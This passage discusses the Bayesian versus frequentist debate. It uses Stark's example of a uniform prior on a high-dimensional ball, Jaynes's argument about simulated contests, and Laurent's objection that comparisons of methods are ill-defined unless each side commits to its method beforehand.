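Stark's notes explain a related problem with turning a constraint into a prior. Suppose we know only that 100 quantities have squares that add up to at most 1, so that they form a point within a distance of 1 from the origin. A uniform prior over the allowed points, though it looks neutral, gives a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% that the distance is above 0.95, before anyone has collected any data. A uniform prior on the distance instead puts 95% of the probability in the ball of radius 0.95, which has only 0.6% of the volume. A confidence procedure can use the constraint without a prior, by considering only the allowed points.

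Jaynes could reply that these are arguments for choosing a better prior, and a better prior does exist for each of these questions. He also thought that a simulated contest couldn't refute him. To simulate a fair contest, someone has to decide how often each true value occurs, and a Bayesian who knows those frequencies will necessarily have the best average result. This argument holds for averages, but not for the 100 laboratories measuring one quantity, where the frequencies of other values are irrelevant.

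Laurent's more serious objection was that Jaynes's challenge isn't well defined. He asked which prior gives "the" Bayesian interval and which procedure gives "the" frequentist one. Jaynes chose a poor confidence procedure for the failure times, and Laurent's own example likewise uses a poor prior. Neither side can lose if each may change its method after seeing the counterexample. If both must commit beforehand, the confidence interval wins in Laurent's trial, and the most powerful confidence procedure loses in the submarine example when the bubbles are close together.
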